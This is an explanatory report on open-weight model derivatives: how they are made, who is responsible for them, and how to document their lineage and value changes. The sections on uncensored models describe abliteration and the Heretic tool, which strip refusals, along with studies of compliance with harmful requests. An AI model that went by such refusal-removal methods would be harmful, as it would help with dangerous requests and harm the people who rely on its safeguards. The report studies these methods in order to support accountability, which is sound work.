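# Fine-tuned open-weight models: documenting where they come from and deciding who is responsible for them

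## How a derivative is made and what "responsible" can mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are numbers (billions of them in most large language models) that the developer sets by training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file can run the model without asking the developer, and can alter the weights and publish the result. A model made this way from another model's weights is a derivative. The model it came from directly is its parent, the original is the base model, and the full line of parents and changes is its lineage.

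Calling a model "open-weight" implies less disclosure than calling it "open source". The best-known definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, also asks for detailed information about the training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. None of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares comes with the full data recipe. People who build on these models therefore inherit behaviour whose origins they usually cannot inspect.

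Hugging Face is a model hub, a site that hosts models for others to download. It keeps each model in a repository, which its *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) put the number of model repositories at 2.9 million in July 2026, and by late October the site's *Models* listing showed 3,192,960.

Most repositories on Hugging Face see little use. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer review, 85.6% of the repositories have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. There were 2.96 million repositories at the time, so that 1.5% is about 44,000. Many of the most downloaded models cannot refuse a request or take a side. For example, The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for one small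 model that turns sentences into numbers for search. Download counts are also a rough guide to influence, because someone can merge an obscure model into a popular one.

### Four ways of making a derivative

Fine-tuning starts with a parent model's weights and a new set of examples, and produces a complete new set of weights of the same size. The maker uses the same kind of training as the original developer, but on far less data. For each example, the training program measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. In earlier work that Bin Adil and Aamir cite, such training barely changed the directions of a base model's parameters, but it can still change the model's behaviour a good deal.

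Training an adapter also starts from a parent model and new examples, but it leaves the parent's weights unchanged and produces a small file of extra weights to load beside them. In the most common design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the file holds two thin matrices, B and A, for each large weight matrix W that it modifies, and the model runs with W + BA in place of W. A square W with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. If the thin matrices are 16 wide, B and A together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% as many. One person with modest equipment can train an adapter and share it. Anyone can also add BA to W permanently, which produces a full-size model that looks like an ordinary fine-tune.

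Quantization makes a copy of a finished model with its weights rounded to lower precision. A model with 7 billion weights is a download of roughly 15 GB before quantization. Bin Adil and Aamir examined a roughly four-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a model of that size from the French developer Mistral, and the copy was 4.4 GB. A sample of its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the parent's, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity with an unrelated model of the same shape was 0.003. Rounding can still change some answers, so tests on the parent are good but not conclusive evidence of how the quantized copy behaves.

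A merge takes in the weights of two or more models, generally fine-tunes of one base, and produces a single model, usually without further training. One standard recipe is

W = W₀ + Σ λᵢ (Wᵢ − W₀)

where W₀ is the base and the Wᵢ are the fine-tunes. Each difference Wᵢ − W₀ is what one round of fine-tuning changed, and λᵢ is the share of that change the merger decides to keep. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that the other mainstream recipes are linear or close to it. The behaviour does not blend so neatly. If one parent declines a request and the other answers it, a half-and-half merge may decline always, never, or only for some wordings, and the merger has to test it to find out.

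In Longpre and colleagues' sample of the most-downloaded models, quantized models accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before. Models made by adapter-style training accounted for 8.8% and merges for 1.3%. Makers often combine the steps, so one file may be a quantized copy of a merge of two fine-tunes. In distillation, which is not one of the four steps, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. This can pass on behaviour without copying any weights.

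### Where refusals and a viewpoint come from

The developer of a language model first trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, and it has no settled policy on what to decline. In a second phase, the developer trains the model on sample conversations that show the desired kind of answer. Often, people or another model following written guidelines also choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes similar answers more likely. Refusals mostly come from this second phase, because the guidelines list requests to decline, the samples show how to decline them, and the graders prefer answers that do so.

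A model's default viewpoint comes from both training phases. Mostly English text covers the laws, holidays and manners of some countries more fully than those of others. The guidelines then determine whether the model gives one answer to a question about a disputed border, surveys the positions or politely deflects. The model has a default way of answering even questions the developer never considered.

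These rules are stored in the same numbers that carry grammar and arithmetic, not in a separate list, so further training on different examples can change them like anything else the model has learned. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can also filter requests, screen answers, close accounts or replace the model overnight. These controls don't apply to someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home. A licence may forbid certain changes, but anyone with the weights can still make them.

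A model's value configuration is the set of choices that determine what it refuses, favours or treats as normal. A configurer is any person or organisation that makes one of those choices. Some configurers make them openly. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes a medical model that researchers in Lausanne built with the Red Cross and tuned to its humanitarian guidelines. Others make them by accident, for instance by training on whatever conversations they had available.

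### The people in the chain

The base developer trains the original model and sets its initial refusals and defaults. A dataset maker collects or writes the examples that others train on, and may never work with a model directly. The fine-tuner, a term that can include adapter makers, picks a parent model and a dataset and runs the training. The merger picks which parent models to combine and in what proportions.

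A re-packager converts a model into a form that is easier to run, most often by quantizing it. Re-packagers get less attention than developers but reach many users. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. The AI Wire counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models locally, and Qwen published only 54 of them. In the hub's October listing, a text model called flint had about 14,000 downloads, while a re-packaged copy from the community account Unsloth had 178,000.

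The hub stores the files, makes them searchable and can take them down. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, according to PetaPixel's *Nvidia Goes All-In on Open AI Models* (2026). Nvidia had already published more than 500 models there, so the hub's owner would also be one of its larger uploaders. The last two parties in the chain are the deployer, who uses a model in a product or service, and the user, who types the question.

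One party can hold several of these roles, and a party's role is a poor guide to its size or resources. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantizations or other adaptations of Chinese ones, so large companies work downstream too. But individuals do a growing share of the work. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, users without any affiliation rose from 17% of downloads to 39% in 2025, while companies fell from about 70% to 37%. The number of derivatives is also growing. Hugging Face's summer review, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By December the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

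An invented chain of five models shows how the choices pile up.

| Model | Who made it, and how | What the maker settled |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | A company trained it from scratch | It declines questions about exact drug doses and assumes an English-speaking reader |
| Alder-Clinic | A nurses' association fine-tuned Alder on Spanish questions and answers that a university had published | It answers dose questions, because its readers are clinicians, and takes one country's guidelines as normal |
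| Alder-Blunt | An uploader known only by a username trained an adapter for Alder and folded it in | It gives short, confident answers with few warnings |
| Alder-Mix | A hobbyist merged Alder-Clinic and Alder-Blunt | The shares, 0.6 and 0.4, which gave the best score on a general-knowledge quiz |
| Alder-Mix-4bit | A re-packager's script quantized Alder-Mix | Nothing about values, at least on purpose |

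A firm then uses Alder-Mix-4bit to run the chat window of an online pharmacy and adds a standing instruction to be friendly and brief. A customer asks how many painkillers she can take in a day. She gets a confident reply with a number that is too high.

At least six parties helped shape that reply as configurers: the company, the university, the nurses, the uploader, the hobbyist and the firm. The university's part is easy to miss, but it chose the questions and model answers that taught Alder-Clinic what a proper reply about doses looks like. The hobbyist's only contribution to the values was two numbers, the share given to each parent. Because the shares add up to one, the merging formula reduces to a weighted average of the two parents, and nobody had written down how a model made this way would answer a question about painkillers.

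### Four questions in one word

If a newspaper calls the hobbyist responsible for the wrong dose, it may mean that he caused the error, that he deserves blame for it, that he should explain and correct it, or that he should pay for the harm. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Whether someone caused the bad answer depends on what would have happened without their contribution. If the nurses had never fine-tuned Alder, the merged model might have declined the question. With a different second parent, it might have given the right number and a warning. If neither Alder-Clinic nor Alder-Blunt gives the bad answer when tested alone, then the hobbyist's merge produced it. But the company that trained Alder is also a cause, since Alder-Mix would not exist without Alder, so causation alone picks out too many people to be much use. Establishing causation also requires a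 record of the steps. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models on the hub had no documented parentage, and the hub's family graph, the model tree, relies on parents that uploaders declare.

Blame depends on what a person knew, what they could have foreseen and what else they could have done. The nurses caused the model to answer dose questions but did nothing wrong, provided they told readers that they had built it for clinicians. The hobbyist never tried a medical question on a model with a medical parent, which looks careless. He might reply that he gave away an experiment and promised nothing, and that the firm chose to put it in front of patients. Few volunteers could publish if they had to test for every foreseeable use, but if they owe no care at all, all the testing falls to deployers, who may know less about the file than anyone before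 them in the chain. The firm has the weakest excuse, because it knew that its customers would ask about medicines.

The duty to explain and correct concerns what happens next, and it makes most sense to assign it to whoever has the knowledge to explain or the access to correct, who are often different people. The nurses can explain why dose questions get an answer, and the hobbyist can say how he chose the shares. The firm can switch off the chat window within minutes. The hub can remove the page, but not the copies already downloaded. Someone may have a duty to correct a fault without having caused it or deserving blame, just as a shop has to take a faulty kettle off its shelves.

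Law and contract determine who must pay, and that need not be whoever is to blame. Under strict liability, for example, a producer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody proves carelessness. A contract can shift that cost to a supplier, and an insurer may end up covering it. The uploader of Alder-Blunt may deserve much of the blame but will pay nothing as long as nobody can identify them. The customer would most likely claim against the pharmacy or the firm that installed its chat window, since she can name them.

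## What uncensored and community-aligned derivatives change

An uncensored derivative is a model whose maker set out to reduce or remove its parent's refusals. A community-aligned derivative is one whose maker adapted it to the language, norms or viewpoint of a particular group, as the nurses did with Alder-Clinic in the invented chain. Unlike many other fine-tuners, who change a model's values without meaning to, these makers do so deliberately, although they rarely know everything the change will affect.

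### What uncensored models answer

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) surveyed uncensored models on Hugging Face and tested a sample of them. The survey searched model names, tags and model cards (the documents that makers publish with their models) for 18 terms, including "uncensored" and "roleplay". By 9 September 2025, it had found 8,608 repositories of text-generating models on 1,303 accounts. These were less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million of one ordinary Qwen model.

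Sokhansanj then gave 50 requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers, counting partial help as compliance. On a sample of 300 answers, its compliance judgments matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, quotes 74.1% for the modified models, a figure from an earlier preprint of Sokhansanj's study.

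The gap is large, but most of the 20 modified models had no parent among the five controls, so the study mainly compares two groups, not the same model before and after. One control, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests, and the other four averaged about 14%. The requests also vary widely in harmfulness. One is for instructions for making methamphetamine at home, and another is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese rules restrict and many other countries allow. The 80% figure is therefore not a rate of help with crime. Compliance rose from about zero to more than 75% for plainly harmful instructions such as phishing scripts, and it rose least for requests that invited prejudice. But the 50 requests are spread over more than a dozen categories, so each category's figure is based on only a few requests.

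Larger models were not systematically more compliant than smaller ones. Some models with 14 billion parameters matched or exceeded the compliance of models with 70 billion, and the second most compliant model was a quantized copy. These results give reviewers no reason to approve a small model without checking it. However, the smallest of the 20 models had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the most common size in the whole collection, which was about 8 billion.

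The top five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 received 85.8%. The study's abstract wrongly attributes the 60% to the top 5% of providers. That would be about 65 accounts, and their share must be at least the 85.8% that the top 20 received. The largest account, with 21.5% of downloads, mainly re-packages models that other people altered, so someone who writes to it will often reach a person who chose none of the model's values. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had altered models themselves, and 61% of these had published only one.

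### Why the counts differ

A keyword search finds models whose makers advertise the modification. It misses models described in other words, models on other hubs, and models that lost their refusals by accident, which nobody labels. It can also include models that don't belong, such as a roleplay model that writes stories but keeps all its refusals. When 10a Labs ran its own keyword search, a GPT-5 classifier rejected 30.3% of the 17,727 repositories the search returned, and no person checked the classifier's decisions.

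*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), an NPR report from May, put the number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face at over 6,000. "Abliterated" means that a model's makers edited its weights directly to suppress refusals, instead of retraining it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, gave a count for July under three labels.

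| Source | Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models matching any of 18 terms, copies included |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 altered models, 8,164 re-packaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | One label, "abliterated"; about 600 in 2024 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Three labels: "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic" |

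Copies account for much of the difference. Re-packagers make an average of 2.4 copies of each altered model, so a count of repositories includes one person's decision to remove refusals three or four times. The best available figures are about 3,500 for separate decisions and about 12,000 for places to download the resulting models.

The two news counts can't measure growth between May and July. The July figure covers three labels but is only slightly higher than the May figure, which covers one, so the two searches probably covered different fields. The tenfold rise since 2024 also partly reflects makers switching from retraining models to editing them. The 10a Labs count is a better measure because it used one procedure throughout. It found about 89 newly altered models a month before November 2025, when a tool that automates the work came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards.

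### The argument over publishing them

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that build on uncensored models, and 30% of them use a family of models made by Eric Hartford. In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Hartford argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. A novelist may need dialogue for a murderer, an adult may want erotic fiction, and a curious person may want to know how a bomb works without wanting to build one. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WYSU that uncensored models also help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals.

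These uses are real, and a model that refuses them fails its user. But each use requires removing only a few refusals, while a typical uncensored release aims to remove them all and is offered to everyone, including the novelist who has no need for a phishing script. Nobody can show what the typical user does, either. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but it used a classifier that nobody had checked, and such a count misses people who run a model privately.

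Hartford also argues that because he owns the computer the model runs on, the model should do what he asks, as his toaster does. He tells readers that they are responsible for the output, just as they would be for a knife or a car. This is fair for someone who chooses an uncensored model and uses it alone, but it fits the online pharmacy badly, since the customer who read the wrong dose did not choose the model. Hartford himself accepts that a public-facing chatbot should resist answering dangerous questions.

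The essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that the training behind refusals is mainly good at preventing accidental harm to everyday users. If that is right, an uncensored release helps a determined criminal less than it appears to, because the refusals were never much of an obstacle. But a firm that adopts an uncensored model for its customers gives up that protection against accidental harm.

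Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, the tool behind the jump in late 2025. He told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine".

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether uncensoring a model changes only its refusals. The study compared one model from Google's Gemma family and one from Qwen with uncensored versions of each by the same maker. All four read identical briefings on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks and made 21,600 bets on whether each share would rise or fall. None refused the task, yet the uncensored versions bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. On a scale from 0 to 1, their stated confidence was 0.008 lower for Gemma and 0.109 higher for Qwen. Fafuła discarded one full run because the uncensored Gemma came with an outdated formatting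 file that garbled its instructions. The paper is a draft by one independent researcher and covers a single task. Even so, a deployer who swaps in an uncensored version should expect it to behave somewhat differently, even on questions that the original model would answer.

Weidmann's broader complaint is that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. There is evidence that commercial models' refusals have a political slant. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive laws, although the researchers were asking from Australia. The Board could not determine whether the cause was the training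 data, deliberate limits or both. The finding is a better argument for removing some refusals than for removing all of them, because a maker who objects to the slant could restore political criticism and leave the refusals about weapons in place.

Critics are most worried about scale. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals can remove a model's restrictions themselves, but that this is very different from offering the unrestricted model to everyone. The models are also getting more capable. Stokel-Walker reports an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once researchers removed its restrictions.

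Weidmann replies that a model is an information tool like a search engine, and that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their power would become permanent. WYSU reports that Weidmann's tool can finish in a few minutes, which supports the view that anyone who wants an uncensored model will get one. But data on GitHub applications suggests that convenience still matters. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and 10a Labs found that the rise began before the surge in altered models and coincided with easier installation. This is a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that published copies make no difference. Published copies are also hard to withdraw, because deleting an original leaves the re-packaged versions in place.

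### Adapting a model to a community

Hartford's first argument is cultural. He considers the alignment of OpenAI's models broadly American and progressive, and writes that every "demographic and interest group deserves their model". He proposes removing the developer's values so that each group can then add its own.

The weakness of this plan is that the model still has a viewpoint after the first step. The uncensored versions in Fafuła's test had acquired their own slant, and a model's default viewpoint also comes from the documents it first learned from. A commenter on Hartford's essay asked how Hartford would recognise a biased answer and whether he would simply add his own bias. Groups do adapt models, though, and the cases differ in who chose the values and how.

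The American search company Perplexity made R1 1776, a derivative of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, gives the purpose as removing "Chinese Communist Party censorship". Perplexity chose the values itself, and according to eWeek its staff identified the sensitive topics and trained the model further on them. eWeek quotes the team as saying it could not use R1 without first reducing its "bias and censorship". Perplexity published the weights and described its test, in which human annotators and other models used more than 1,000 examples in several languages to judge how often R1 1776 evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. It also reported that the model's mathematics and reasoning scores matched those of DeepSeek-R1. The card does not describe the training examples.

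The card promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", but a test for evasion cannot establish that, because a model can answer every question about Taiwan directly and still give one side's account each time. The card also mentions no consultation with Chinese readers, though many of these answers concern their history and government. Other makers have since built on the model, and the card's model tree lists 11 fine-tunes and 12 quantized versions, all of which start from Perplexity's choices.

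The public knows less about most adaptations to a language. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) looked at two popular derivatives of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. SauerkrautLM, which the account VAGOsolutions had tuned to improve its German, had about 8,000 downloads in the month before the study. The other, a Chinese chat model from an account in an individual's name, had about 41,000. The researchers lacked full information on the training data and methods, so they could not say whose idea of a proper answer either model had learned.

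The researchers then gave both models English prompts chosen to provoke abuse. Replies were toxic 7.2% of the time for the parent, 5.7% for the German model and 10.2% for the Chinese model. Across all the prompts in the study, neither model differed credibly from its parent. The test did not measure how the models behave in German or Chinese, the languages their users chose them for.

The Lausanne medical model's values are easier to trace. A doctor who dislikes an answer can look up the Red Cross's guidelines and raise the disagreement with the Red Cross.

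Each case raises the question of who may speak for a community. Members of a group seldom agree, and Hartford himself notes that every country has factions. A government can claim a mandate, but its rules may silence part of the population. In the Oversight Board's test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing the law against insulting him. A Thai model trained to do the same would comply with Thai law but fail the Thais who want that law changed. A professional body can speak for its members on professional matters but little else. A company or volunteer has no mandate but can still make a model that many people find useful.

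A sensible rule is that makers should claim only what their process supports. Others can check the claim "trained on the Red Cross's guidelines", but they can't check "reflects humanitarian values". Makers and adopters also need a stronger mandate when people have less choice about using the model. Someone who dislikes a hobbyist's model for Catholics can ignore it, but a pupil can't ignore a model that their school has adopted, so the school should be able to say who set the model's values and how parents can object. Sokhansanj suggests that models adapted to communities or individuals might reduce the demand for fully uncensored ones, but his data don't test this.

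### Changes that nobody intended

Fine-tuning can change a model's refusals or politics even when the fine-tuner has no interest in either. In their main experiment, Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft that the developers had already trained to avoid harmful replies. They trained each on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. An automatic classifier then scored the models' replies to 2,400 prompts. Five of the six became more toxic, while Meta's Llama 2 showed no credible change. Google's Gemma 2B changed most, from 1.1% toxic replies to 8.8%.

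The same study found no simple pattern among derivatives that other people had published. An uncensored version of Llama 2 gave toxic replies 10.0% of the time, against 6.3% for its parent, but an uncensored Gemma 2 barely differed from its parent (0.8% against 0.6%). A Gemma model tuned for customer support gave toxic replies 2.4% of the time, against 1.1% for its parent. Refusing less is evidently separate from being abusive, and a model's stated purpose is a poor guide to how abusive it will be. None of the makers had published a safety test.

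Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but later work finds the same kind of loss. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions hardly moved, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to explain how to make illegal substances. A fine-tuner who checked only the medical score would have missed this change. A carefully calibrated correction to the weights brought refusals back up to 72.0%. In a separate run, the same kind of correction at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

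Training in the same field can also make some models safer and others less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares published medical fine-tunes with their parent models. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their parents, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The effect on Google's MedGemma depended on model size.

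A model's political views can shift in this way too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that training on narrow, apparently harmless datasets of the kind people use for ordinary adaptation can shift a model's ideology on unrelated topics. It also cites a study by Terry in which training a model on preferences among sports teams changed its political beliefs. A test of refusals would miss such a change, because the model answers as readily as before and only the content of its answers differs.

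These results affect how much blame an accidental configurer deserves. Because researchers have repeatedly published the effect, a fine-tuner in 2026 can foresee that refusals may weaken, but cannot predict the size or direction of the change without a test. It is reasonable to expect a maker to briefly test the model on harmful requests before and after training, since this costs far less than the training itself, but not to expect a volunteer to find every shift in political opinion.

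Outsiders can't do this checking for everyone. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models and kept 14 for evaluation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the number and variety of models, the steady release of new ones, and the cost of any test that requires further fine-tuning.

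## Writing the record of parents and changed values

Someone who publishes a derivative knows which model they started from, what they trained it on and what they wanted it to do differently. Other people can recover these facts only with difficulty, if at all. The usual place to record them is the model card. On Hugging Face, this is a text file that starts with labelled fields for the hub's software, followed by free text for human readers. The fields show how the model is related to others. The hub has no field for a change of values, so that has to be described in the free text.

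### Declaring the parent

The main field, `base_model`, takes the model's direct parent, which, despite the field's name, may itself be a fine-tune. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the hub's guide to filling in a card, uses the example of Zephyr, a fine-tune of Mistral-7B. The maker of a merge lists all of its parents. A second field, `base_model_relation`, takes one of four values: finetune, adapter, quantized or merge. If the uploader leaves it empty, the hub infers the relation.

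For the licence, the uploader picks a standard identifier such as `apache-2.0`, or writes `other` and adds the licence's name and a link to its text. The parent's terms may limit this choice, although many uploaders ignore them. The nurses' association in the invented chain would put this at the top of Alder-Clinic's card:

```
language: es
license: other
license_name: alder-community-licence
license_link: LICENSE
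base_model: alder-ai/alder
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- example-university/clinical-questions
```

Alder-Mix's model card would list both Alder-Clinic and Alder-Blunt under `base_model`, and Alder-Mix-4bit's would list only Alder-Mix. The hub turns each declaration into a tag on the child model's page with the relation and the parent's name, and these links make up the model tree. A visitor to Alder's page can see its fine-tunes, and someone who finds Alder-Mix-4bit can trace it back to Alder one parent at a time.

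The scheme is simpler than some uploaders wanted. When one asked for a separate field for the original model, the staff member julien-c replied in *Add base_model* that the hub had settled on one field for fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies, and admitted having been too lazy to work out a finer classification. There is still no separate value for distillation, so a model trained on another model's answers can appear in the tree without a link to that model.

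Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the declared links to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree, for IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 147 models in five generations. Granite had 18 children, of which 5 were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, so the remaining 128 models all descend from those two.

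If the maker of one of those two fine-tunes had left `base_model` empty, a branch would have dropped off Granite's tree. If the maker had changed how the model answers political questions without recording it, everyone further along the branch could have unknowingly inherited the change. A missing declaration also affects searches. Hugging Face added a switch in May 2026 that hides all derivatives so that only base models appear, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A derivative with no declared parent presumably stays in that list, next to models that companies trained from scratch.

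### What the fields leave out

`base_model` records the parent's name but not its version. A developer can replace the files in a repository without renaming it, so "fine-tuned from Alder" may refer to weights that are no longer on the page. Each saved state of a repository has an identifier, called a commit, which the maker can copy on the day of the download. A file hash, a short string that a program computes from the file's contents, is stronger evidence because changing even one weight changes it. Anyone with a copy of the parent, from any site, can compute the hash and check whether they have the same file.

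A list of parents is not enough to rebuild a merged model. The maker should also give the merge method and each parent's share, or publish the settings file used for the merge. The hobbyist would record a weighted average of 0.6 Alder-Clinic and 0.4 Alder-Blunt, chosen because it scored best on a general-knowledge quiz. The entry should include that reason so that adopters can see that nobody chose the shares with medicines in mind.

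Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to give each quantized version its own repository, link it to the original and document any difference in performance. That is enough for most users, but anyone who wants to rebuild the file also needs the recipe used to quantize it.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tried to rebuild the quantized copies of four Qwen models from what the publisher had disclosed. They had the full-precision weights, the release number of the quantizing program and the calibration file, which holds statistics on which weights matter most. None of the four files they rebuilt in a popular four-bit format matched the published version. For some models, the format's name did not show which parts the publisher had kept at higher precision, and the model cards gave no compiler settings. Once Liu and Tsai supplied both, 7 of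 the 8 files they tried (a four-bit and an eight-bit copy of each model) matched exactly on a standard PC processor.

They also tried to recreate one of the calibration files from the text the publisher had used. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using the recreated file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A re-packager should therefore publish the calibration file itself, with its hash. An inexact rebuild may still behave the same, though. In one test, the compiler setting changed the weights but worsened a standard measure of text prediction by only 0.06%, within the margin of error.

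The `datasets` field links to training datasets on the hub. The text should add the version, the number of examples and what the maker removed or rewrote. It should also state whether the examples include refusals, since training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. If the maker can't publish the data, describing who wrote the examples and what instructions they followed still helps. Longpre and colleagues had to hire trained annotators to record the parents, training methods and data sources of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, because the hub's metadata often lacks this information.

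The record should also name any teacher models, whose output the maker used for training. Suppose the university drafted half of its model answers with a commercial chatbot. Alder-Clinic's tone, and some of its caution, may come from a company that appears nowhere in its model tree. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this the hidden heritage problem. People downstream can't tell whether a model's refusals and norms come from its maker or from some other system.

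Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card", a template that makers would fill in when they release a model. Its heritage section has fields for the base model and its exact version, any further pretraining, the merging method and changes to the architecture. The maker then lists other models that influenced this one and how, for example by writing training examples or scoring answers. Further fields cover what each one influenced (skills, style, refusals or safety norms) and the proportion of the training data that came from it. Makers can tick "unknown" for some of these, which is more useful than a blank, because a blank could also mean "none".

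The template's section on alignment provenance records how the model acquired its refusals and default behaviors. It lists kinds of training that can shape these, such as training on sample answers, human ratings or an AI model's ratings. For each, the maker states whether they used it and where the feedback came from. A maker who used AI ratings also names the rating model and states what proportion of its ratings people checked.

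### Stating the change and testing it

The safety card has no line for who chose a model's values or on whose behalf, and some of its checklists assume that declining is always the safe choice. One box under medical content reads "Avoids treatment or prescription instructions". Alder-Clinic would fail that check on purpose. A maker who changes values deliberately therefore needs to add a short statement of what changed, why, for whom and who decided. The nurses might write:

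> Alder-Clinic gives exact adult doses, which Alder usually declines to give. Our clinical committee asked for this because members need doses during a shift. The model follows our national guidelines as of January 2026. We designed it for nurses and doctors, not for patients.

The maker of an uncensored derivative can say plainly that they aimed to remove every refusal and that nobody chose what would replace them. "Less biased" and "more helpful" are poor entries because a reader can't tell from them which answers will differ.

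A before-and-after test shows whether the statement is true. The nurses write 200 questions about doses and keep them out of the training data. They put them to both Alder and Alder-Clinic, with the same standing instructions and settings. They also check that each model has the right formatting file, to avoid the error that spoiled one of Fafuła's runs. Two nurses then mark each reply as answered or declined without knowing which model wrote it. They count 38 answers from Alder and 160 from Alder-Clinic.

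The 200 questions are only a sample of those that somebody might ask, so the record should give a margin of error. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of questions, p is the share that the model answered, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Alder's share is 19%, with an interval of about 14% to 25%. Alder-Clinic's is 80%, with an interval of about 74% to 85%. The intervals are so far apart that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. With only 50 questions, the interval for a share of 80% would be wider, at 67% to 89%.

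Because both models received the same questions, the nurses can also compare the replies in pairs. Suppose both models answered 36 of the questions, only Alder-Clinic answered 124, and only Alder answered 2. The increase is then 61 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 54 to 68. These intervals account only for chance in which questions the nurses wrote, not for a poorly chosen set, such as one that leaves out children's doses.

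A test of the intended change can't detect unintended ones, so the nurses add three smaller sets.

| Questions | What the nurses counted | Alder | Alder-Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 about doses, in English | Answered | 38 (14–25%) | 160 (74–85%) |
| 100 about doses, which nurses wrote in Spanish | Answered | 22 (15–31%) | 91 (84–95%) |
| 100 harmless ones that sound alarming | Declined | 9 (5–16%) | 4 (2–10%) |
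| 100 harmful requests unrelated to medicine | Answered | 5 (2–11%) | 17 (11–26%) |

The Spanish set matters most to the members because it is in the language they will use. The English set shows how the models compare in the language Alder was built for, but a maker who used only that set would learn little about how the model behaves at work. The nurses also check the 91 Spanish answers against the guidelines and find that 84 agree.

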